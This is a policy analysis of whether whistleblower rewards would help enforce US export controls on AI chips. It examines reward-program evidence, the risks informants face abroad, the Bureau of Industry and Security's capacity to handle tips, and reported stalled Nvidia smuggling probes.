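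That comparison makes whistleblowing look safer than it is. The records don't contain anyone's salary, so the study uses the median income of the neighborhood where a person lives. Someone who loses half her salary but keeps her house would appear to have lost nothing. Also, most people received nothing and a few received a great deal, so the $140,000 average doesn't show what a typical whistleblower can expect.

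Whistleblowers' later careers are similarly mixed. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a networking site, the average gap before the next job was about a year, and 52 percent found a job at least as good as their old one. Another 21 percent became self-employed. People whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep their online profiles up to date, so the true figures are probably worse.

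Even people who win large awards may regret the experience. *Whistle-blowers' experiences in fraud litigation against pharmaceutical companies*, a study led by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, examined the motives and experiences of people who had helped bring major cases against drug companies. Bankhead (2010) reports that many felt the money did not match what they had sacrificed. The researchers warned that the process itself could discourage others from coming forward.

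### Delay

Rewards can lead to delays because a whistleblower may wait for the violation to grow before reporting it, and the agency may take years to act and pay.

The SEC reduced eight of its 48 awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. It reduced another four because the person had taken part in the violation or profited from it. The records don't show why the eight waited, and fear and uncertainty cause delay as well as greed.

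The government's part usually takes longer. False Claims Act suits stay secret while the Justice Department investigates, for about two years in most cases, and litigation took another 1.3 years on average in Dey and colleagues' sample. The early version of the study of SEC and Justice Department penalties found that whistleblowers lengthened the process by ten months on average, according to JD Supra, perhaps because they gave investigators more to check. The published version found that proceedings began sooner. Both findings can be true if a tip starts a case earlier but also expands it.

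Tax whistleblowers wait the longest. The IRS can't pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals and the amount recovered is final, so large awards have often taken around ten years. An employee who faces retaliation would have to live on savings in the meantime.

The agency also needs money on hand when old awards fall due. The SEC granted $60 million in new awards in fiscal 2025 but paid out $170 million, mostly for awards it had granted earlier. Almost no money from new penalties went into its award fund that year, but the fund had started the year with $362 million, which was enough to cover the payments.

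### Britain's argument over rewards

British financial regulators looked at this evidence in 2014 and decided against rewards. Parliament had asked the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority whether Britain should copy the American programs. In a joint reply, they strongly opposed the idea, arguing that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports.

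They also had practical objections. Rewards in the United States went only to the few people whose information led to a large fine, and did nothing for others who had taken a risk. Rewards could weaken companies' own reporting systems, tempt people to make malicious reports or to let a violation grow before reporting it, and give defense lawyers an easy way to attack a paid witness. A reward program would also need an expensive staff.

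Butler and colleagues are right that the claim about evidence is incorrect. By 2014, the comparison between health care and other industries had been in print for four years. David Engstrom's articles on the False Claims Act, published in or before 2014, had found that the data did not bear out several of the feared distortions. But there was less evidence at the time than supporters of rewards tended to admit. The studies of False Claims Act rewards and of accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank came years later, so a regulator could reasonably have said in 2014 that the case was unproven.

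The later studies found no sign that larger rewards had damaged internal reporting or mainly brought in worthless claims. The regulators were right that few people get paid, and the SEC made just 65 awards in its latest year, but a program meant to obtain information doesn't have to pay everyone who supplies it. The studies don't settle whether rewards make witnesses less credible to juries. Whistleblowers' cases led to longer prison sentences in the study by Call and colleagues, but hardly any of those whistleblowers had been promised SEC money, so juries rarely had a reward to hold against them.

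Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, previously paid informants small sums at its own discretion. In November 2025 it introduced a reward of 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected, for information that brings in at least £1.5 million. The new scheme targets large companies, wealthy individuals and offshore evasion. It closely resembles the IRS program, and informants are likely to face a similarly long wait for payment.

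## Whether rewards would work against chip smugglers and front companies

The best evidence for whistleblower rewards comes from hospitals and listed companies. When a hospital overbills Medicare, its billing clerks can see the false claims, American law protects a clerk who reports them, and the hospital can usually pay a large fine. A chip-smuggling scheme also has insiders who know about it, but they often live where American law doesn't protect them, and they may work for a company with almost no money to collect.

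### Who would know about a violation

A smuggler needs people to order the servers, store them, repack them and drive them to the airport, whereas two executives can inflate a company's profits by themselves. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, expects tips from the staff of American exporters, server makers and distributors, and of resellers and data centers in the countries the chips pass through. Freight workers, foundry engineers, rival sellers and analysts who take chips apart could also notice signs of smuggling.

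| Possible whistleblower | What they might see | Could they earn an award under the Senate bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or shipping staff at a server maker | A customer ordering more servers than its data center could hold | Yes, and the employer can probably pay a fine |
| Distributor's staff | One buyer using several names, or payments from a stranger to the deal | Yes, if the distributor has assets within reach |
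| Freight forwarder's staff | Servers with new labels and a second set of papers for Hong Kong | Yes, but the smuggler may be a shell company |
| Data center technician | Empty racks, dummy servers, or a suspiciously low power bill | Yes, but the operator may also be a shell |
| Foundry engineer | A design that makes no sense for the customer's business | Yes, but probably only if the foundry pays a fine |
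| Rival seller | A competitor offering banned chips to Chinese buyers | Yes, as an individual |
| Teardown analyst | A foreign foundry's silicon inside a barred firm's product | Yes, as an individual who reports before anyone else |

Most of these people would see only part of the scheme. A freight worker may know that the crates are going to Shenzhen but not that their contents need a license. A distributor's clerk knows the license rules but sees only a delivery address in Malaysia. A hospital's billing clerk, by contrast, can often compare the treatment with what was charged. Many honest tips about smuggling would therefore look weak until the Bureau of Industry and Security matched them with other information. The bill lets people report jointly, but a clerk in California and a driver in Johor are unlikely to find each other.

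Loyalty could also keep people quiet. The organizers may be relatives or long-standing business partners, and in Abbink and Wu's bribery experiment, rewards worked much less well between people who kept dealing with each other. Hired workers are more likely to report a scheme, since someone who spends a week in a warehouse covering Nvidia labels has little reason to be loyal to the organizer.

### What a report is worth to the person making it

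A potential whistleblower's expected gain is

p × C × s − L.

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a penalty, C is the fine the government collects, s is the whistleblower's share of that fine, and L is what the whistleblower loses by reporting, such as pay.

Take Maya, the shipping scheduler whose employer sold $300 million worth of servers to a company in Malaysia that sent them on to Shenzhen. Suppose again that the Bureau would settle for $200 million, and that a lead reaching it today has a 10 percent chance of ending in a penalty, as in the invented figures from the earlier deterrence example. A reward of 20 percent of the settlement is realistic, because the SEC paid three Merrill Lynch insiders $83 million out of a $415 million settlement, according to Grunewald. Maya would then have a 10 percent chance of receiving $40 million, which is worth $4 million on average. If reporting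 would cost her $1 million in lost earnings, her expected gain is $3 million.

Now take Arif, a bookkeeper at the Malaysian company. He knows more than Maya because he has seen the invoices to the customers in Shenzhen. But his employer is a front company with $500,000 in the bank, so his prospects of a reward depend on whether Maya's manager knew about the scheme. If the manager knew, the Bureau could use Arif's records to fine the American company as well. The table is based on the assumption that Arif's report is half as likely as Maya's to lead to a penalty, since most of the evidence is abroad.

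| | Maya | Arif, if the American seller knew | Arif, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Fine collected (C) | $200 million | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Award share (s) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected award | $4 million | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Personal cost (L) | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Expected gain** | **$3 million** | **$1.9 million** | **−$95,000** |

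If the American seller knew nothing, Arif is better off staying silent. Even if a penalty were certain, he would earn only $100,000, just enough to cover his losses. The Bureau could still fine the seller, but Grunewald writes that it is reportedly reluctant to do so without evidence that the company knew.

Arif probably can't tell from Johor what a manager in California knew. If he thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance the seller was involved, his expected award is about $105,000, slightly more than his costs. But nearly all of that comes from a one-in-400 chance of winning $40 million, and few people would give up their livelihood for those odds.

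Maya's expected gain of $3 million is also less attractive than it looks, because she has a 90 percent chance of losing $1 million and getting nothing. Delay would make it less attractive still. If the award took ten years and she discounted future money by 5 percent a year, her expected award would be worth about $2.5 million today. Her chance of success may also be lower than 10 percent. A source quoted in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* said smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce". If her chance of success were 5 percent, her expected gain would fall to $1 million, even without any delay.

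Some people risk much less than others by reporting a smuggler, so the program may get tips even about shell companies. A former employee has no job to lose, an unpaid supplier may want revenge, and a rival gains customers if the smuggler goes out of business. The anonymous tipster in the Singapore case came forward with no American reward on offer. Rewards would do most to sway people in Maya's position, who have good jobs and could keep them by saying nothing.

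### Collecting fines abroad

The Bureau can order a company in Johor to pay $10 million, but it can't take the money out of a Malaysian bank. Courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. IAPS acknowledges that the United States may have to go through diplomatic channels. The foreign government may have other priorities. IAPS also acknowledges that a small reseller may be unable to pay the fine for even a moderately large diversion.

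The Bureau has stronger measures against such companies. It can bar them from receiving American goods or put them on the Entity List, which can ruin a distributor that depends on American products. But neither measure brings in a fine, so a whistleblower would get no award even if the tip shut down a smuggling route.

The best evidence on rewards comes from agencies with easier targets. A listed company has bank accounts, shareholders and its listing to protect, and a hospital that wants to keep treating Medicare patients has good reason to settle. Berger and Lee's estimate of how much rewards deter fraud comes entirely from listed companies. It may be a fair guide to how an American server maker would respond, but it is a poor guide to a front company that its owners could abandon next month.

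Supporters reply that many of the important companies are within reach of US enforcement. The major server makers and distributors usually have their headquarters in the United States, and foreign companies often have assets, customers or bank accounts there. Grunewald gives the example of Supermicro, a California company that the short seller Hindenburg Research accused of supplying a Russian distributor despite sanctions. This is a good reply if a few very large buyers account for much of the smuggling, because buyers of that size need a large supplier. But the supplier must also have done something the Bureau is willing to punish. In the Gatekeeper case, nothing in the court papers indicated that Lenovo took part.

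### Paying for tips about companies with no money

Congress could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads agents to seize smuggled chips, whether or not anyone pays a fine. If the payment is $1 million and Arif thinks he has a 20 percent chance of getting it, his expected payment is $200,000, twice his personal cost. A server costs about $280,000, so the government would pay less than the price of four servers to stop a shipment of perhaps fifty. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program already offers rewards for information about terrorism, whether or not the government collects a fine. Congress would have to provide the money, because the fund in the Senate bill would receive only fines.

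Fixed payments could reward staged smuggling, a problem that percentage awards largely avoid. A trader could put a few old chips in a crate, have a friend report the shipment, and profit when agents seized it. To prevent this, the payment would have to stay well below the value of the goods.

Paying a share of the forfeited goods does this automatically. If agents seized $20 million worth of chips, a 20 percent share would be $4 million, and a 10 percent chance of that is worth $400,000 to Arif. It would also encourage people to report early. The maximum fine grows with every shipment, but agents can seize only chips that haven't yet reached China, so Arif would do best to report while the crates were still in the warehouse. Congress would have to change the award formula in the Senate bill to allow awards based on forfeited goods.

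Forfeiture is also difficult when the chips are abroad. Malaysian police would have to seize crates in Johor, and the Malaysian government might keep the goods. A supplier defrauded of the servers might also claim them back. But chips are easier to sell than most contraband, since an American data center could lawfully buy them.

Some informants would need to leave their country, and money alone wouldn't get them into another one. The United States offers up to 200 visas a year to people who inform on criminal organizations, but the Senate bill doesn't mention visas. The bill would let the fund pay for "activities that support" whistleblower protections, which might cover moving expenses. The Commerce Department can't issue visas itself, so it would need an agreement with the Justice Department and immigration officials before it could promise one. Relocation is expensive and would suit only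 a few sources, such as an accountant who could expose a whole network.

### The danger to people in China and Southeast Asia

Whistleblowers in China risk much more than their jobs, because reporting a smuggling ring could expose an intelligence operation. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, has a working group that helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The *Times* relied on serving and former security officials in Asia, the United States and Europe. Not every smuggling ring necessarily has the ministry's help, but an employee may have no way of knowing which ones do.

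Chinese officials could easily treat a paid tip as spying. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director said Chinese companies in AI and semiconductors were legitimate targets for espionage. China's commerce ministry responded by threatening severe punishment under laws including the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). A shipping clerk who sent company records to Washington in the hope of $10 million would have trouble convincing those officials that it wasn't espionage.

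Chinese state media already warn people about taking foreigners' money for information. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) describes a researcher who advised a foreign consulting firm for pay and revealed details of Chinese research projects. The authorities didn't prosecute him because he reported himself. He had worked on classified defense research, so his position was very different from a clerk's. But the offer of leniency gives anyone who regrets contacting a foreign agency a reason to confess, and possibly to identify others.

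A newer rule could apply even without an accusation of spying. Decree 835, which China's cabinet issued in April 2026, forbids any organization or individual from helping to carry out "improper" foreign measures that reach into China, according to a translation of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The Ministry of Justice decides which measures are improper. It first used this power in May, against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese security equipment maker, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes a second announcement in August, also against European measures.

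China's commerce ministry has not used the decree against American chip controls, but it could do so quickly, since it made its first announcement only a month after the decree took effect. In May 2025 the ministry had already warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*).

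The penalties under Decree 835 include fines and restrictions on leaving China. The decree also refers to criminal liability for individuals, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). A Chinese company that lost money because of the tip could also sue the whistleblower. A 2024 claim under an older counter-sanctions law ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, or about $14 million.

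Since September 2026, China has also been able to stop its citizens from leaving the country if officials decide that they have violated technology export controls or threatened national security, according to ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026). A Chinese whistleblower who wanted to relocate would have to leave before anyone became suspicious. Relatives who stayed behind might also suffer. The US government warned in a November 30 advisory that China's six new decrees expose companies' staff and their families to prosecution, asset seizures and travel bans, according to Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026).

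It is hard to say how often China would use these powers against individual informants. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says China had used its older countermeasures relatively rarely. But Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to China's trade blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, in 2025, compared with three in 2024. No prosecution for tipping off the Bureau appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that informants would be safe, because the Bureau has never paid for tips and China might keep such a case secret.

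One of the 2025 additions was TechInsights, the Canadian firm behind the Huawei teardown. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused it and several other companies of offenses that included having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". The order forbids people in China to send the firm data, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts in Canada can still buy and open Huawei's products, but their colleagues or contacts in China would now break the law by helping.

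Whistleblowers elsewhere in Asia are safer, as long as they stay out of China. Arif might lose his job and face angry business partners, but as a Malaysian citizen in Malaysia, he has little to fear from an exit ban. A Chinese citizen doing the same job in Johor, with parents in Guangdong, would risk much more. Decree 835 can also apply to conduct outside China that has an "appropriate" connection to the country, a term nobody has yet defined.

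The Senate bill's secrecy rules would help these people less than they would help Maya. The Attorney General could still show a whistleblower's evidence to a grand jury, and share it with possible witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation. If only four people had seen an invoice, the smuggler would soon work out who had sent it. Paying the award could also expose the whistleblower, since a large transfer from the US Treasury to an account in Shenzhen would attract attention. The safest way to use a tip from China is to find other evidence with it, such as a warehouse in New Jersey or a customs record in Malaysia, so that prosecutors never need the source's documents in court.

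### How far American protection reaches

American courts have repeatedly refused to protect whistleblowers who work abroad. In *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014), the case of the Taiwanese compliance officer, the Second Circuit presumed that an American law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The whistleblower law's ban on retaliation covered every employer, with the words "no employer", but the judges held that such general wording did not show clearly enough that the ban applied abroad. Siemens's listing on the New York Stock Exchange did not change the outcome.

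Liu also argued that because the SEC's reward program seemed to accept foreigners, the protection against retaliation should cover them too. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014), the court answered that even if foreigners could earn rewards, this would not extend the ban on retaliation. The ruling weakens the case for protecting foreigners under the Senate bill, which also begins its ban with "no employer" and provides only for serving subpoenas on witnesses inside the United States.

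Courts have rejected whistleblower claims even from people abroad who work for subsidiaries of American companies. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from an employee in Hong Kong whose employer belonged to an American investment bank, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially*. In 2024 another appeals court ruled against a Canadian who worked remotely for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary (*Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, on Justia). A 2025 article on Mondaq describes courts as settling on a simple rule against claims from people who work abroad, although at least one judge has let such a claim proceed.

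Congress could fix part of this by adding a sentence that applies the protection to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A Supermicro employee in Taiwan could then sue a company with assets in California. That wouldn't help Arif, because a front company that can't pay a fine couldn't cover his lost wages either.

Some foreigners will report anyway. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, according to IAPS. But someone in Germany who reports accounting fraud is not usually exposing a project that a foreign intelligence agency supports, so fewer people in China would probably come forward than the SEC's experience suggests.

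### Staged violations, false reports and compliance costs

People who staged a violation through their own company would lose money, since the award is only part of the fine. Using a company with no money wouldn't help, because there would be no fine to share.

The scheme could be profitable if someone else's company paid the fine. For example, a salesman at an American distributor could approve a $5 million order from a friend's front company, knowing that the servers will go to China. The distributor could face a fine of up to $10 million, and the friend could report the sale, collect up to $3 million and share it with the salesman. Both would risk prison, and each could later report the other. Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful reward programs, and adds that an attempt would reveal weaknesses in the company's checks. That offers little reassurance, because the servers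 would already be in China. Denying rewards to anyone who planned or started the violation would be a better safeguard.

False reports are a more likely problem, especially from rivals. A reseller in Singapore might accuse a competitor in the hope that Nvidia's distributors would stop supplying it. The bill's perjury rule and its ban on repeat offenders would do little to discourage an anonymous person abroad, who is hard to prosecute and can file again under another name. But a reseller who wants to hurt a competitor can already send the Bureau a false tip, and doesn't need an award to do so. Rewards would mainly attract people who want money, and they get none unless the accusation leads to a fine. Officials can also check many accusations about chips quickly by asking to see the servers running and comparing serial numbers.

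The third objection is that companies would have to spend more on compliance. IAPS accepts that they might, but says better enforcement may require some extra cost and points out that the SEC's program hasn't obviously harmed the financial industry. The cost is trivial for large orders. For example, sending an engineer to inspect a data center might cost $20,000, or about 0.01 percent of the $170 million order in the Georgia case. On a $1 million order it would be 2 percent, enough to make some distributors turn away small but honest customers in Malaysia or Thailand.

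Chinese law complicates these checks. Decree 834, issued a week before Decree 835, restricts gathering information about supply chains in China, and the American advisory warned that audits and due diligence could lead to penalties, as Stan reports. Debevoise thinks ordinary due diligence is unlikely to break the rule but advises companies to word their questions carefully. A distributor that asked a Singaporean buyer about its Chinese parent company could therefore face Chinese retaliation if it asked too much, or an American fine if it didn't ask enough. Rewards would increase the risk of a fine, because more employees would have a reason to report a careless check.

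### When a foundry makes the chips

In proxy fabrication, unlike in smuggling, one of the companies involved can nearly always pay a fine. The front company may have no money, and the barred designer in China is out of reach, but a foundry that makes advanced chips is worth billions of dollars and depends on American equipment. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported the Huawei scheme when TSMC had made only half of the chips could have earned more than $150 million.

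However, the foundry may also be a victim. Suppose an engineer at the front company has the forged documents that fooled the foundry. The documents would be extremely useful for stopping production, but they would also show that the foundry didn't know who its customer was. The Bureau could still fine the foundry but might choose not to, and the engineer would then earn nothing. A foundry employee with emails showing that managers ignored a warning would have a much better claim to a reward. The Senate bill would thus pay most for evidence against the foundry, even though evidence against the front company might stop the chips just as quickly.

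The sums are so large that even a small chance of an award could be attractive. If the foundry paid $500 million and an engineer at the front company had a 2 percent chance of receiving 20 percent of it, that chance would be worth $2 million on average. An engineer in Singapore might take it, but one in Shenzhen would have to weigh it against a possible prison sentence.

The foundry's engineers have more to lose at work than Maya does. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so someone who reported one of them might struggle to find a similar job. Handing a customer's design to a foreign government could also break local trade-secret laws. And TSMC's New York listing would probably not protect its employees in Taiwan under American law, since Siemens's listing did not help Liu.

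The reward for waiting is especially large at a foundry. An engineer who reported the Huawei scheme after the first 1 percent of the dies were made would have prevented nearly all of the harm. But if TSMC's possible $1 billion fine had shrunk in proportion, the engineer could have earned at most about $3 million, compared with up to $300 million for waiting until the end. A fixed bonus for stopping production early would fit this kind of violation better, and it could be the same whether or not the foundry was to blame.

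Outside analysts may be the easiest to recruit, because they need no access to the scheme and can work from Ottawa or Tokyo. By taking chips apart, they can expose a scheme while the foundry is still producing. They can't catch the first order this way, since the chips must be on sale before anyone can open one. Under the Senate bill, an analyst would have to claim the award as an individual for work an employer had paid for, and might break an employment contract by reporting first. Letting companies claim awards would avoid that conflict and give teardown firms a reason to buy and open more Chinese processors.

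## What happens to a tip inside the government

Suppose Maya, the shipping scheduler, sends her records to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Analysts, engineers, agents and lawyers all have to work on the case before it can end in a penalty, and political appointees at the Commerce Department can redirect or stop the work at any point.

Rewards are meant to bring in better information, and hiring to give agents time to use it, but neither would help much if the people in charge didn't want to pursue a case.

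### Whether an overloaded agency can use more tips

The simplest objection to rewards is that agents already have thousands of cases and leads they can't get through, so another thousand tips would only add to the backlog. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security says the Bureau suffers from "chronic underresourcing", according to CyberScoop.

IAPS replies that whistleblowers would bring better leads, with context and evidence. An agent who starts from a suspicious import figure has to identify the importer, the seller and the route to China, often through one subpoena after another. Maya already has records identifying the buyer and the freight company, and she can tell the agent which manager knew. Knowledge is often the hardest thing to prove in a criminal case. In the Gatekeeper case, information about one warehouse let agents go undercover within two days.

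But agents still have to check what an insider tells them, especially if she stands to earn millions. In the study of larger False Claims Act rewards, investigations took about a third longer, which doesn't suggest that paid tips save work. Nobody seems to have published how many hours an export case takes with or without an insider's help.

The disagreement comes down to a short formula. The number of cases agents can finish in a year is the smaller of

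T × r and K ÷ c.

The number of tips the Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate depends on how many agent-months it has available and how many each case takes. Once there are more credible tips than agents can handle, additional tips don't lead to more investigations. The Bureau can still investigate more of them by reducing the agent-months each case takes, even if it hires nobody.

### An illustrative year of tips

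Apart from the numbers of agents, every figure in this example is an assumption:

- The program brings in 1,000 tips a year, and 10 percent of them are credible.
- Screening a tip takes two working days.
- A case takes 12 agent-months if it starts from an ordinary lead and 6 if it starts from an insider's tip.
- Agents spend a tenth of their time on such cases. The present 150 agents therefore have 180 agent-months a year for them.
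- The 2027 budget request would add 250 agents at home, assuming that 40 of the 290 requested are officers posted abroad. That would raise the total to 480 agent-months.

| Cases finished per year | 150 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards, ordinary leads only | 15 | 40 |
| Rewards, with analysts screening the tips | 30 | 80 |
| Rewards, with agents screening the tips | 12 | 62 |

If insider tips halve the work on a case, rewards could double the number of finished cases from 15 to 30 without any new agents, because agents could drop ordinary leads to work on the tips. If a tip-based case takes the same 12 months as any other, the number would stay at 15, as the critics argue.

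The bottom row shows the risk of having agents screen the tips. Screening 1,000 tips takes 2,000 working days, or a year's work for about nine analysts. If the Bureau has no analysts to spare and gives the job to its agents, they lose about 109 agent-months and finish fewer cases than they would have without rewards. To break even, they would have to finish each insider case in less than five agent-months. Nine analysts therefore make a large difference in this example, though 250 new agents would also spend most of their time on other useful work.

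The results depend on the number and quality of the tips. With 5,000 tips a year, screening would take about 45 analysts, most of the 57 posts that the Bureau has requested for finding leads and prosecuting cases. If only 2 percent of 1,000 tips were credible, there would be 20 cases to investigate. The present agents could handle those, and a shortage of good information would again limit enforcement. The example also counts all cases equally, although one case on the scale of Supermicro would matter more than a year's worth of cases against small resellers.

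#### What the 60-day deadline would change

If 1,000 tips a year arrived evenly, nine analysts could meet the Senate bill's 60-day deadline for deciding whether each one was credible. Five analysts could screen only 550 a year, and new tips would start to miss the deadline after about ten weeks.

Managers could also meet the deadline by rejecting tips that are hard to check, such as one from a driver in Johor who has seen crates but no invoices.

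The deadline covers only this first decision. If the department found 100 reports credible each year, it would have to open 100 investigations, but the present agents could finish only 30. The other 70 would be open without anyone working on them, and after three years this backlog would reach 210. A supervisor would do better to pick the 30 most important cases and tell the other whistleblowers that theirs were waiting.

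### Whether fines could pay for investigators

IAPS also argues that the Bureau could use money from the bill's reward fund to investigate leads. But the fund would be empty at the start, when the program would most need help.

Later, the amount would vary widely. Export penalties total $29 million in the median year. If whistleblowers' tips led to all of those penalties and the whistleblowers received 20 percent, the remaining $23 million would pay for about 44 agents and their support staff. One $200 million settlement in Maya's case would leave $160 million, more than the yearly cost of 290 agents, but the Bureau could not count on another the next year. The fund is better suited to temporary expenses, such as translation, extracting data from seized phones, or borrowing investigators from other agencies.

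Paying investigators from fines would also make it more tempting to pursue companies that can pay instead of smugglers who can't. A $200 million settlement with a server maker would cover salaries, even if raiding a front company's warehouse would keep more chips out of China.

IAPS thinks its proposed limits on the fund would remove this temptation, because awards and the program's core functions would cost little compared with normal penalties. That is true of a small office that reads tips but not of a large team of investigators, since thirty agents would cost about $16 million a year, more than half the penalties in a median year. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the tip investigators a fixed budget that doesn't depend on what they collect.

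Under the Senate bill, fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower would go into the fund, while fines from other cases would still go to the Treasury. The Bureau would therefore gain by crediting a whistleblower, and gain most by then using its discretion not to pay her. Requiring awards, as the House bill does, would remove that temptation.

### The stalled Nvidia cases

On December 3, 2026, CBS News reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and frustrated Commerce investigators began passing cases to the FBI. A former official said staff were "not empowered to pursue the enforcement of the law to its fullest extent".

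Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), a secondhand summary of the CBS story, quotes one source as saying that officials had cut down "50 or 60 investigations" after meetings with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter. The story's sources also blamed Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau.

Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

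The accusers are anonymous, and no list of the stalled cases is public. Agencies also drop cases for good reasons, such as weak evidence or another agency taking over. Former officials had made similar allegations to CBS in November, but some of them may be among the anonymous accusers.

The Bureau's overall record can't show whether sixty cases stalled, because they would be less than 2 percent of the roughly 3,450 its agents had open. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) pointed to an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration. But most of the penalty money in fiscal 2025 came from a chip-design software company and a helicopter company. The departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. So some cases went ahead, but investigators who say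 they had to take theirs to the FBI could still be right.

#### What happened to the Megaspeed investigation

Much more is public about the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-center company. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and the Bureau's agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

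Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a less orderly account that current and former officials gave the *New York Times*. Teter emailed the agents to ask about the case and told them Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some agents thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia could taint the investigation. Work at Commerce stopped suddenly in late 2025, and the officials said the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it. Alice Huang had a relationship with Jensen Huang, and American officials now believe she is a Chinese spy, which he disputes.

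Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which draws on news reports, says the agents received the email in August 2025, declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the correspondence. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", which supports the department's side. But YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after Teter called Kessler, investigators were told to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The department has not said who told them.

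The official explanation for the pause is that the Justice Department asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Such requests are common because civil investigators can spoil a criminal case by alerting suspects. The December indictment shows that the transfer did not end the case, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia's lawyer had permission to contact the agents or what happened to the dozens of other cases.

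Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. That could reflect reluctance in Washington or the usual secrecy of a criminal case.

Lack of information does not seem to have been the main problem with Megaspeed. The Bureau had found the company without help from any known whistleblower, and its agents had inspected the site. If senior officials did hold back the case, neither a reward nor a larger staff would have stopped them.

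### The halt in Entity List additions

Leadership matters even more in cases involving foreign front companies, because the Bureau's main tool against them is the Entity List. Additions to the list stopped after October 9, 2025, a halt that Senator Elizabeth Warren described in her July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee. At its 2023 rate, the Bureau would have added more than 370 parties between then and her letter.

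Warren also asked why there had been "only" four additions in 2026, which contradicts her statement that there had been none. She apparently confused additions with the Bureau's four regulatory notices that year.

Warren cites reports that the Bureau had refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, so the halt was not for lack of candidates. Elsewhere, she cites a report that the administration had blocked the Bureau from listing them. If the White House made the decision, replacing the Bureau's leaders would not change it.

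The administration does not appear to have explained the halt publicly, but trade diplomacy is the most plausible reason. In November 2025, after President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce, the Bureau suspended a rule for one year that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies partly owned by listed parties. New listings would have put the truce at risk. A president can reasonably put the truce first, but companies that should be on the list can keep buying in the meantime.

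Megaspeed was still not on the trade blacklist on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had agreed to blacklist it but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Lotz and Pantazi's *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (2026). Asked about Lutnick's role, Trump said, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker. Delaying a listing can keep a company from learning that the government is interested in it, but Megaspeed had known since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

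### What would still work under an unwilling leadership

Deadlines are the weakest protection. The Bureau has reportedly held some license applications indefinitely despite a 90-day limit on decisions. A whistleblower would also struggle to enforce the new 60-day limit in court, because ECRA exempts most of the Bureau's work from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court also held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

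#### Reports to Congress and subpoenas

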